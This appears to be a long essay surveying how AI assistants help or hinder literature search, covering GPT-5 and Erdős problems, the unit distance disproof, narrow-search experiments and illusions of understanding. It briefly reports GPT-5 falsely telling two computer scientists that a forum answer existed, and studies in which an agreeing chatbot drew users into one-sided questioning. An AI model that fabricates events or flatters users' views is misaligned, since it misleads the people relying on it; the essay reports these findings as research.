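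Zhivotovskiy writes that the reference seemed unrelated at first and that a reader could have mistaken it for a hallucination. He had to work through the older proof to see that it could be restated in his own terms. He and his colleagues then extended their theorem to lists of any desired accuracy and removed a factor from the earlier bound for convex problems. GPT-5 supplied the chance connection, but a less patient reader, or one who knew less geometry, might have dismissed it. Zhivotovskiy had also asked for connections, which he suspected existed. His alternative was to ask a number of experts and hope that one of them knew of a connection.

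### Published answers to "open" problems

The best-documented search for undiscovered public knowledge with a language model used problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom also worked out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly, and wondered whether techniques unknown to Erdős could clear up the more obscure ones. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked as open.

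That month Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked for a published solution and failed to find one.

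For someone interested in overlooked literature, the true story is more useful than the false one. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the searches and describe them in Bubeck and colleagues' collection, gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem or a screenshot of it. They told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress in spite of the label. It located solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. They saw no invented references, although the model was sometimes too enthusiastic about partial progress. (In another case study in the collection, GPT-5 told two computer scientists that one of them had asked their question on a web forum and received an answer. Neither had happened.)

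The papers had stayed hidden for different reasons:

- Problem 339 came from a 100-page paper that listed many other problems and had about 700 citations. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt.
- A 1961 paper settled problem 1043 in a side remark between two theorems. Most of the work was in an earlier paper, in German.
- For problem 750, the relevant paper had a result about something slightly different, and the model supplied the missing step. The problem concerns networks, and asks for a large group of points with no links among them. The paper guaranteed two such groups that together contain nearly all the points, so the larger one contains nearly half, which was enough for a partial result.

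Problem 515 is the closest to the patient safety researcher's difficulty. It asks whether, for certain functions f, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper had answered a more general question about integrals of e^(−F), where F is any subharmonic function, meaning one whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. The function F = λ log|f| is subharmonic, and it makes e^(−F) equal to |f|^(−λ). The paper mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem, and a search for the problem's words or formulas would probably have missed it, just as Arrowsmith could miss a link between two literatures with no common vocabulary. GPT-5 translated the problem into the paper's terms. It later found a 256-page survey from 2018 that mentions the connection on page 27, so at least one specialist already knew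 about it.

The model therefore handled questions worded in another field's terms well. But Sawhney and Sellke had supplied the questions and told it to ignore the label. A mathematician who trusted the site would have had no reason to search for an existing solution, and might have spent months trying to solve the problem. As a student, Sawhney had worked on a problem that somebody had solved in 1976, in a paper unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

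Bloom, Terence Tao and others soon began posting failed searches on the site too, as a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how often AI searches miss papers.

### The unit distance problem

The answers in the Erdős searches were already in print, but the disproof of his unit distance conjecture in May 2026 required a new proof, which used tools from another branch of mathematics. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. In a square grid, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Some longer distances occur more often. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1 and gives about 8n pairs. Larger numbers raise the count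 further, but very slowly, to about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

The model's arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. Grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The number 65 works well because its prime factors, 5 and 13, split further among the Gaussian integers. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems, called number fields, in which each prime splits into more and more factors, creating many more steps of length one. The larger systems could become too sparse to be useful, but algebraic number theorists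 had known since the 1960s how to build an endless sequence of them, called an infinite class field tower, that avoids this.

Specialists had not entirely overlooked number theory. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, who checked and simplified the proof, write that using number fields to look for a counterexample was "not altogether new". One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried it at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, with fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea scary and expected it to fail. Sawin explains why others might have given up. Generalising Erdős's grid in the most natural way, to any single larger number field, gives exactly Erdős's old bound, with no sign that changing the field helps. Mathematicians had also already used class field towers to study codes and sphere packing.

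For most people who worked on the problem, though, the relevant theorems probably were unknown unknowns. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and few of them would know class field theory. Many also had a reason not to look, because they weren't trying to disprove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had considered the problem a little but had never thought of trying to disprove it. According to Bloom, a human discoverer would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to refute what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know enough class field theory to finish. If a good mathematician had an independent one in ten chance of meeting each condition, only one in 10,000 would have met all four.

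OpenAI (2026) reports that it ran a general-purpose model, not one built for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems as a test. Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the proof "in one shot", and Gowers writes that nobody intervened after giving it the problem. Nobody seems to have suggested number theory. The model's reasoning covered ideas from many parts of mathematics, focused mostly on trying to build a counterexample, and included the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." Another system later followed much the same route. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, arrived at the central structure of the argument over 15 rounds of exploration. The system's developers already knew that the conjecture was false when they set it the task.

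Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a hint of k yes-or-no answers can try all 2^k possibilities instead. By this measure, telling a Raynaud's specialist to consider fish oil would have been a hint of about ten yes-or-no answers, since fish oil came 1,025th on the list and 2^10 is 1,024. Gowers guesses that the hints for the unit distance problem were also fairly short, beginning with "look for a counterexample". A model that knows the literature can try many such hints, even if most lead nowhere. Trying many candidates is harder in medicine, where testing one may take a clinical trial, than in mathematics, where a proof can be checked on paper.

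Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group with the same expertise could have found the counterexample if it had spent a similar amount of time. But without the AI's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group or look for a counterexample. She also warns that one success does not show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong.

Wood also complained that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Such citations matter to anyone who wants to learn about a neighbouring field as well as use it. The nine mathematicians traced the ideas through the literature themselves and found a published theorem about class field towers that would have simplified part of the AI's argument.

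## How the wording of a question limits the answer: the narrow search experiments

The mathematicians who used GPT-5 to look for solutions to Erdős's problems gave it each problem in full. People rarely word a search that carefully. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them may type "caffeine health risks", and a search engine that ranks pages by relevance will return pages about risks. Those pages may all be accurate, but the searcher learns almost nothing about the benefits.

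*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, with 9,906 participants. The narrow search effect has two parts. People's existing beliefs shape the words they search with, and the search tool then returns whatever lies closest to those words. The tool doesn't need to know anything about the user, unlike in a "filter bubble", where software learns a person's tastes and caters to them. Even if everyone who types the same words gets the same results, people who type different words can end up with different views.

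Confirmation bias can affect the questions people ask and the evidence they attend to once they have it. If the second effect dominated, broader search results would achieve little, because people would skip the parts they disliked. Leung and Urminsky expected the first to matter more on everyday topics, where most people have an opinion but no great stake in it.

### From belief to query and back

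In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the slant of each term. In the second study, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and did the same for it.

On every topic, people's beliefs correlated weakly with the slant of their search terms. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.34, which means that between 2% and 12% of the variation in slant went with differences in belief. On the six set topics, between 9% and 34% of the terms were slanted in either direction, so most were neutral. Only 8% of the people in the food study said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and excluding them lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.31.

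Nothing in the studies supports the claim, in Tulane University's press release *The silent force behind online echo chambers?*, that 90% of people unknowingly phrase their queries to match their beliefs. The figure may be a garbled version of the finding that about 90% of people said they were not looking for confirmation.

Leung and Urminsky measured how a slanted query affects the beliefs of the person who uses it. In six studies with 1,658 people in total, they randomly assigned participants to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinion. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started out with similar beliefs. People who searched for the benefits of caffeine rated its health effects at 5.06 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.51 for those who searched for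 the risks and 4.43 for those who searched for both. The wording alone might have swayed people, so Leung and Urminsky also showed 251 people the same page of results but told each of them that it came from one of these three searches. Beliefs did not differ between the three groups.

Another 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to one of the slanted queries. The answers acknowledged the other side. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes the usual answer as about three paragraphs of detail on what the user asked, followed by a caveat. Despite the caveat, people's beliefs leaned the way the query was slanted.

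The table gives each effect size as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average beliefs divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

| Topic | Terms with a slant | Correlation of belief and slant | Effect of assigned query, Google results (d) | Effect of assigned query, ChatGPT (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | printed as 0.1 |
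| Petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | – |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | – |
| A food or drink of one's choice | – | 0.34 | 0.35 (printed as 1.97) | – |

Two of the published effect sizes cannot be right. For the food study, Leung and Urminsky report a d of 1.97, which would be enormous. But the two averages were 4.30 and 3.62, and the test statistic, with 674 people, implies a d of about 0.35. The same numbers imply a standard deviation of about 1.96 points, so the printed 1.97 is probably the standard deviation rather than d. For caffeine and ChatGPT, they report a d of 0.1 and call it highly significant. With about 97 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. If the significance level is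 correct, d must have been at least 0.48, in line with the other three topics.

### How much the wording matters in ordinary searches

The assigned queries were as slanted as possible, whereas most people write neutral ones. A study of 751 people was more realistic because half of them chose their own words when they searched Google for the health effects of caffeine. The other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Beliefs before the search predicted beliefs after it in both groups, with a slope of 0.64 for those who used their own words and 0.55 for those who used the balanced term. The slant of the search term accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%.

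So people mostly kept their earlier beliefs, and their choice of search terms accounted for a small part of that. The effect is an average that includes many people who wrote neutral terms and were presumably unaffected. It could be large for the minority who wrote slanted terms, and it can influence choices as well as opinions. Leung and Urminsky assigned 346 students in the Netherlands to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

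### What reduced the effect

The most obvious remedy is to search again. Leung and Urminsky asked half of 130 people to run a second search on caffeine before giving their final opinion. The final opinions of those who searched twice correlated at 0.73 with their initial beliefs, compared with 0.58 for people who searched once. The study was small, so the difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people noticed the slant in their first results and corrected it.

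Asking people to think about the wording worked better. Of 431 people assigned to search for either benefits or risks, half first considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. This cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. Urminsky has since said that making people aware of the problem "didn't seem to work very well", but nearly halving the gap is a good result for a single question, especially as nobody had to run the opposite search.

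The remaining studies changed the tool rather than the user's behavior. In three of them, participants used what they took to be a new search engine. Some saw Google's results for their own term, while others saw results for a balanced term or a mixture. The broader results changed participants' average beliefs, and participants rated those results as no less useful or relevant.

The last study did the same with a chatbot. Each of the 793 participants wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities. ChatGPT received the question with hidden instructions to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced view with pros, cons and several perspectives. Both sets of instructions limited the answer to about 250 words. People who got the broad answer ended up with a more favourable view of ageing minds (an average of 3.98, compared with 3.40; d of about 0.4). Again, both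 groups found their answers equally useful and relevant.

Leung and Urminsky describe such changes as belief updating, but none of their studies checked whether the new beliefs were more accurate. In the chatbot study, only the narrow instructions asked for accuracy. If thinking gets worse with age on balance, the broad answers may have moved people away from the truth by giving equal space to the ways it improves. Urminsky warns in Chicago Booth Review that broadening helps only if the added information is as good as what it supplements. A broader search on where Barack Obama was born, for example, would bring in conspiracy theories.

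Studies that did check accuracy have produced mixed results. In the first experiment of *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, searching online made people 7.2 percentage points more likely to rate a true news story as true, but also 5.7 points more likely to rate a false or misleading one as true. By contrast, *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports that searching reduced belief in a piece of misinformation in Japan, whatever the searcher's goal. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the claim and had been told to look for support. Both findings could be right if the effect of searching depends on what is online about the particular claim. A broader answer is therefore more useful to researchers as a list of things to check than as a verdict.

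Another remedy is for the software to rewrite the question. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early version of Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4 sometimes turned a slanted query such as "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. According to Urminsky, the effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. Bing did not do this consistently, and the effect remained for caffeine.

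### Do people ask more slanted questions in a chat?

Leung and Urminsky's participants wrote one query and got one answer. In a conversation, each answer can influence the next question. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had already studied this with two experiments on contested American policy questions, such as whether the government should provide universal health care.

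In the first, 115 people researched a topic for a short essay, using at least three queries. Each person used an ordinary search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. Sharma and colleagues took the percentage of each person's queries that leaned towards their existing view and subtracted the percentage that leaned against it. Someone with three queries leaning towards their view and two against it would score 20%.

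The average score was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. People in the chatbot groups wrote about three and a half queries each, so 15% means about half a query more on their own side than on the other. That is a small lean, but search engine users showed almost none. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write longer and more opinionated messages in a chat because it resembles talking to someone.

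The slanted questions had limited effects. The essays were equally one-sided in all three groups, and people's stated attitudes hardly changed. Sharma and colleagues think the chatbot's balanced answers may have made up for the questions. But when everyone then read an article on each side, chatbot users favoured the one they already agreed with by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users. That finding needs repeating because each chatbot group had fewer than 40 people.

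The source links made no difference to the questions people asked, probably because people rarely clicked on them. Across both experiments, participants clicked on an average of 0.43 links per session. Search engine users had to open documents to learn anything, and on average they clicked 4.5 times on articles that agreed with them and 3.3 times on articles that did not. They also favoured their own side, but they saw a good deal of what the other side had written.

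In the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new people a chatbot that either shared or opposed their view. They compared these people with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than a fully randomised one. People with the agreeing chatbot scored 42.9% on one-sided querying, compared with 15.6% for the neutral group. A typical follow-up was "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities." People with the agreeing chatbot did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

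The disagreeing chatbot did little to change what people asked. Its users scored 12.3%, not reliably different from the neutral group. It may have affected what they wrote. In their essays, sentences supporting their own view outnumbered opposing ones by 16 percentage points, compared with 35 points for the neutral group, but that difference was of borderline statistical significance. An assistant that disagrees may lead its users to include opposing points in an essay without making them more curious about those points. An agreeable assistant seems to encourage its users to ask for more of the same, and they may not notice.

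### Newer models and a catalogue nobody had seen

Nobody appears to have repeated the test of slanted queries with a model from 2025 or 2026. Two experiments from 2026 compare chat with older ways of searching, and one of them addresses unknown unknowns more directly than any study above.

In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to find the event they would most like to attend in a catalogue of about 4,000 concerts, plays, matches and other events in New York City. To give participants a reason to search properly, one in twenty won a prize, which could be a ticket to the event they had chosen. Some participants used menus and a plain search box, some used only a chatbot, and others had both the menus and the chatbot. The three menu categories were music, sports, and arts and theatre.

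People with only the chatbot searched an average of 1.10 of the three categories, compared with 1.87 for people with menus and 1.62 for people with both. They also made more requests for things the catalogue did not contain (1.17 per person, compared with 0.60 and 0.36 respectively). One user asked for "food related events", a category that did not exist. Without a menu, people had to guess what was available, and the chatbot gave them whatever was closest to their guess.

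This hurt only people who came without a particular artist or team in mind. With the chatbot alone, they valued the event they chose $15.89 less than similar people with menus, and $21.14 less than those with both. People who already had an artist or team in mind did as well with the chatbot as with the menus. Adding the chatbot to the menus did no harm but had no measurable benefit.

Allu and Kagan assigned each chatbot user to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and the choice of model made no difference. They conclude that platforms should spend their money on the interface and not on better models. But the test was narrow, because the same software chose which events to display in every case and the models only wrote the accompanying text. A strong model that could run its own searches might have answered a request for a fun evening with a concert, a play and a basketball game. Searching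 a new category also took more effort in the chat, where users had to write a new message, than in the menu, where they only had to click once. Allu and Kagan found that the interface caused people to search fewer categories, but they caution that they cannot say this caused the worse choices.

In the other experiment, *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), people studied nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google without its AI summaries. According to their diaries, the ChatGPT users began with narrower and more personal questions and explored less of the subject. ChatGPT also tended to supply finished products, such as a meal plan, instead of the principles behind them. On average, its users did worse on a test at the end, especially on questions that required judgement. A personal question is often the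 quickest way to a useful answer, so people who only wanted a meal plan may have been well served. A researcher who asks for code to analyse her own 400 incident reports is similarly giving up breadth for a quick, useful answer.

Unlike the chatbots in most of these experiments, today's assistants write their own searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek send several queries for one question and often revise them using what they have just read and what the user said earlier. This could help a lot with unfamiliar vocabulary. If one retrieved page mentions that ecologists call these cases "singletons", the next query can include the word. But drawing on the earlier conversation also carries the user's assumptions into queries the user never sees. The search tools behind these assistants also return few results and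 favour certain websites, which further narrows the range of sources.

The choice of assistant also affects the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares five AI and traditional search systems on 11,000 real queries, and finds that the same query can produce different sources, summaries and phrasing depending on the system. Putting the same question to a second system is therefore an easy way to see other sources, though they will still be limited to the question as asked.

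### From two sides of a question to another field

All of these participants were members of the public or students, and a trained researcher might search more carefully. But scholarly search engines can have the same weakness. In *Examining bias perpetuation in academic search engines*, Kacperski, Bielig and colleagues (2023) searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar for the "risks" and the "benefits" of six things, including coffee, vaccines and cryptocurrencies, over eight days in September 2022. They scored each abstract in the top ten results as 1 if it reported only benefits, −1 if only risks, and 0 if both or neither.

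Queries about benefits generally produced papers with higher scores. The gap was largest for technology, at 0.71 for cryptocurrencies on Google Scholar and 0.87 on Semantic Scholar. The gap reversed in two of the twelve comparisons. Searching Semantic Scholar for the risks of Covid vaccines brought up more papers reporting benefits than searching for the benefits did, and the same happened to a lesser degree with coffee on Google Scholar. Kacperski and colleagues suggest that the engines heavily weighted the literal word "risks", which also appears in papers that find the risks to be small. About six in ten abstracts reported both risks and benefits or neither, so a researcher who read past the titles would often have seen the other side anyway.

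Narrow wording matters most when it hides a refutation. Suppose the patient safety researcher believes that tired nurses cause most medication errors. If she searches for evidence that fatigue causes errors, she may collect twenty supportive papers and never see the study that found no link. She can easily guard against this by also searching for the opposite claim, or by asking an assistant for the best evidence on each side.

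A chatbot with the broad instructions would not have led her to the ecologists' formula for unseen species. Except in the study of event listings, "broad" meant covering both sides of one question, and her question about under-reporting has no slant for a balanced answer to correct. The chatbot might have given her the arguments for and against anonymous reporting forms, and her opinion of the forms might have changed. Imagining the opposite query would not have helped her either, because no opposite of "under-reporting" is related to ecology.

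The mechanism still applies to her, although her wording came from her training rather than her opinions. The menus in Allu and Kagan's experiment may be a better model for a remedy, since they showed people categories they had not thought of. But those menus had only three entries, and somebody had already sorted every event into one of them. An assistant could draft a similar menu of research fields for her problem. A short menu might leave out ecology, while one with 199 entries, as in Hanson's scheme, would mean she again had to decide which fields to spend an afternoon on.

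## Feeling informed after a search or an AI summary

The patient safety researcher can miss the ecologists' method even when her assistant mentions it in the last line of an answer, because by then she feels informed and has stopped looking. This could be common if easy explanations make people feel they understand more than they do, and if that feeling makes them stop looking. Psychologists have studied the feeling for more than twenty years, but they have much less evidence about whether it makes people stop.

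### Explaining a zipper

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their test. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They next wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

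People overestimated their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta less than their understanding of how devices work. Someone who tries to recall a capital city finds out at once whether they can, but someone who is familiar with zippers may think they understand how one works until they have to explain it.

Part of the drop may instead come from how participants read the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" has two meanings. A person who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker wants to know how to connect a phone, not how radio waves carry sound. Some participants may have rated their ability to use a zipper, and lowered the rating only when they realised the question was about its mechanism. The same confusion can lead a researcher to make mistakes, because they may know how to apply a borrowed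 formula without knowing when it fails.

Experts have the illusion too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most likely. He calculated the right answer, but his explanation would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

A researcher can also use the test as a remedy, by trying to explain a topic before closing the window. This should reveal gaps in what they know about the topic, but probably not a field that the explanation didn't need. The patient safety researcher might discover that she can't say why nurses leave errors unreported, but trying to explain the topic wouldn't lead her to research on insects.

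### Searching raises confidence about other subjects

*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) tested whether using the internet inflates people's view of their own knowledge. Some participants looked up explanations online and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on subjects unrelated to those explanations, and the searchers gave themselves higher ratings.

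Fisher and colleagues ran nine experiments, each with at least 302 participants according to Real Good Center's *Google this* (2015), and several tested other explanations for the effect. It remained when they controlled for time spent, what people read and how freely they could search. Searchers might also have assumed that they could go online again to answer the new questions, so the experimenters asked people how active their brains would be while answering, with more activity representing better explanations. Searchers still expected more activity. General overconfidence did not explain the results either. The last three experiments traced the effect to the act of querying a search engine, and it appeared even when the search found nothing.

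Eliseev and Marsh (2023) later replicated the effect four times in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Both teams measured what people believed about themselves, so the results don't show that searchers explain things badly.

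Fisher told NPR in *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015) that looking things up online takes so little effort that people never have to face their ignorance and ask for help. Using an AI assistant takes even less effort, but its users do ask for help, in full sentences, so they may find it easier to remember that the knowledge isn't their own.

If assistants do have this effect, inflated confidence about unrelated subjects matters more for neighbouring fields than overconfidence about the subject at hand. Wade and Kidd found that people's curiosity depended on what they thought they knew. A researcher who has just looked things up successfully might therefore feel less need to ask about subjects they have not looked up. This inference combines two separate lines of experiments, and the evidence about curiosity comes from trivia questions.

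### AI summaries and lists of links

Fisher's searchers were overconfident compared with people who had not searched. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compares AI summaries with web search, which is the better alternative here. Its seven experiments had 10,462 participants in total.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn about planting a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and received the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The third, on healthy living, compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview, so both groups used the same company's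 product. Differences in the facts or the brand therefore can't explain the shallower knowledge. The effect persisted when the summaries included live web links, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that chatbot users rarely click on sources.

People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. Their texts were shorter and more similar to each other. In another experiment, 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the subject. According to infoDOCKET (2025), they found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

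This is good evidence that people learn less deeply from summaries, but not that summaries give them an illusion of knowledge. The people who had read summaries said they had learned less, and their advice suggests they were right. Someone who knows they have only skimmed a subject can go back to it when it matters. Melumad and Yun's participants had little reason to, because their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

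The comparison also doesn't account for what people might do with the time they save. A researcher who learns two-thirds as much about a subject in half the time can look at twice as many subjects, which may be a good trade for someone seeking breadth. The similarity of the texts is more worrying, because if everyone in a field reads similar summaries, they will probably overlook many of the same things.

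### Comparing confidence with knowledge

To detect an illusion of understanding, researchers have to measure both how much people think they understand and how much they do. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, measured both for three versions of a language-model tool. People using a standard chatbot thought they understood a lot but had the lowest measured learning. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains without a matching rise in frustration. The third version, based on what they call future-self explanations, took more effort but brought people's confidence closest to their actual understanding.

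*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar mismatch among undergraduates. Students who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged, but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. In an earlier experiment, students who used language models instead of a search engine put in less mental effort and explored a scientific question in less depth (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024, *Cognitive ease at a cost*).

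Other results are more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which all associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. It also warns that the research is young and that its methods vary widely. These gains are compatible with Eleftheriou and colleagues' results, since a teacher who builds a chatbot into a course can require students to do some of the work themselves. A researcher who asks for a quick overview will usually be using the standard chatbot, with no teacher to require that work.

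*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured confidence among novices doing computer-based biology tasks with or without language models. Both groups were badly overconfident. When people were 100% confident, those with a model scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%, so access to a model narrowed the gap between confidence and performance by about 10 points. But the gap may have narrowed only because the model's help raised their scores, not because they became better at judging their own performance. That distinction matters less to a researcher who always has an assistant open, though the assistant helps only with the questions they ask it.

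### Messeri and Crockett's argument

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett have made the most ambitious argument that AI can make scientists feel better informed than they are. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. As an Oracle, AI searches and summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses. As a Surrogate, it supplies substitute data, such as the answers of simulated participants. As a Quant, it analyses data too large or complex for people, and as an Arbiter, it judges papers and proposals. An assistant that explains an unfamiliar field is an Oracle.

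Their glossary defines three illusions of understanding:

- The illusion of explanatory depth is the mistaken belief that one's understanding is deeper or more comprehensive than it is.
- The illusion of exploratory breadth is scientists' mistaken belief that they are exploring all testable hypotheses, when they are exploring only the narrower set that AI tools can test.
- The illusion of objectivity is the mistaken belief that AI tools have no standpoint, or represent every standpoint, when they reflect those of their developers and training data.

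Nobody can know everything, so people trust others who know more, and sometimes mistake that knowledge for their own. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people said they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it well, although they had no other basis for saying so. This suggests that users may also mistake an AI assistant's knowledge for their own.

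Messeri and Crockett then argue that scientists are especially likely to trust AI. Experiments have found that people trust it more when a task seems objective, when it is harder and when their workload is heavy. AI tools also promise simple, broad and quantitative explanations, which people find most satisfying. Trusted tools that save time will spread, along with the questions and methods that suit them. In an example they give from before AI, questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour when online studies became popular in social science, because questionnaires are easier to run online. With many new results coming in, scientists who use AI could fail to notice that their search has narrowed.

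Part of this argument is that people tend to trust AI more outside their own expertise, where they are also less able to spot mistakes. Messeri and Crockett consider the risks low when researchers use AI for tasks they could do themselves, but someone using an assistant for breadth is exploring a field they don't know well enough to do the work themselves. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) adds that an Oracle can summarise only what it has access to, so work that is badly indexed or not in English is at a disadvantage.

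### What exploratory breadth means

The illusion of exploratory breadth concerns which hypotheses scientists test, but it is easily confused with the belief that one has read more widely than one has. In an interview with Scientific American, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri described it as the case "where someone thinks they're examining more than they are". She worried that people would mistake the questions AI is good at answering for all the questions one could ask.

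Suppose patient safety researchers start using AI to classify incident reports because it can label 400,000 in an afternoon. They publish hundreds of papers on patterns in the reports. Hardly anyone spends a month on a ward watching how nurses prepare drugs, and eventually people forget that watching them would answer different questions. These researchers would have the illusion of exploratory breadth, even if each of them had read everything written about hospitals.

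The researcher who misses the ecologists' formula has a different problem. Estimating unseen kinds of error from counts is a quantitative task that an AI tool can do in a second, so the hypothesis is well within what AI can test. If she believes her page on incident reporting covers everything relevant, her mistake is closer to the illusion of explanatory depth, which Messeri and Crockett define to include overestimating how comprehensive one's understanding is.

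Messeri and Crockett's article is an argument and reports no measurements of its own. The experiments they cite support the steps about trust and overconfidence fairly well. Their conclusion that science will become narrower without scientists noticing is a prediction, and large studies of published papers would test it better than more experiments on individuals. They also say that more sophisticated models cannot overcome these illusions, and that human-like ones may make them worse. The first claim seems too strong for the reading of literature, since a model that included the ecologists' formula at the top of its answer without being asked would correct at least one mistaken belief.

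### A simulation and other replies

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated the prediction. Each of 100 imaginary researchers starts with a random strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In the main version, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a choice that works for one researcher may fail for another. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful colleague, tries changing a decision within their own expertise, or consults an AI that can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. The simplest AI tells everyone to copy those ten decisions from whoever is doing best, whatever the person asking has decided about the other ten. Researchers accept advice only if it improves their results.

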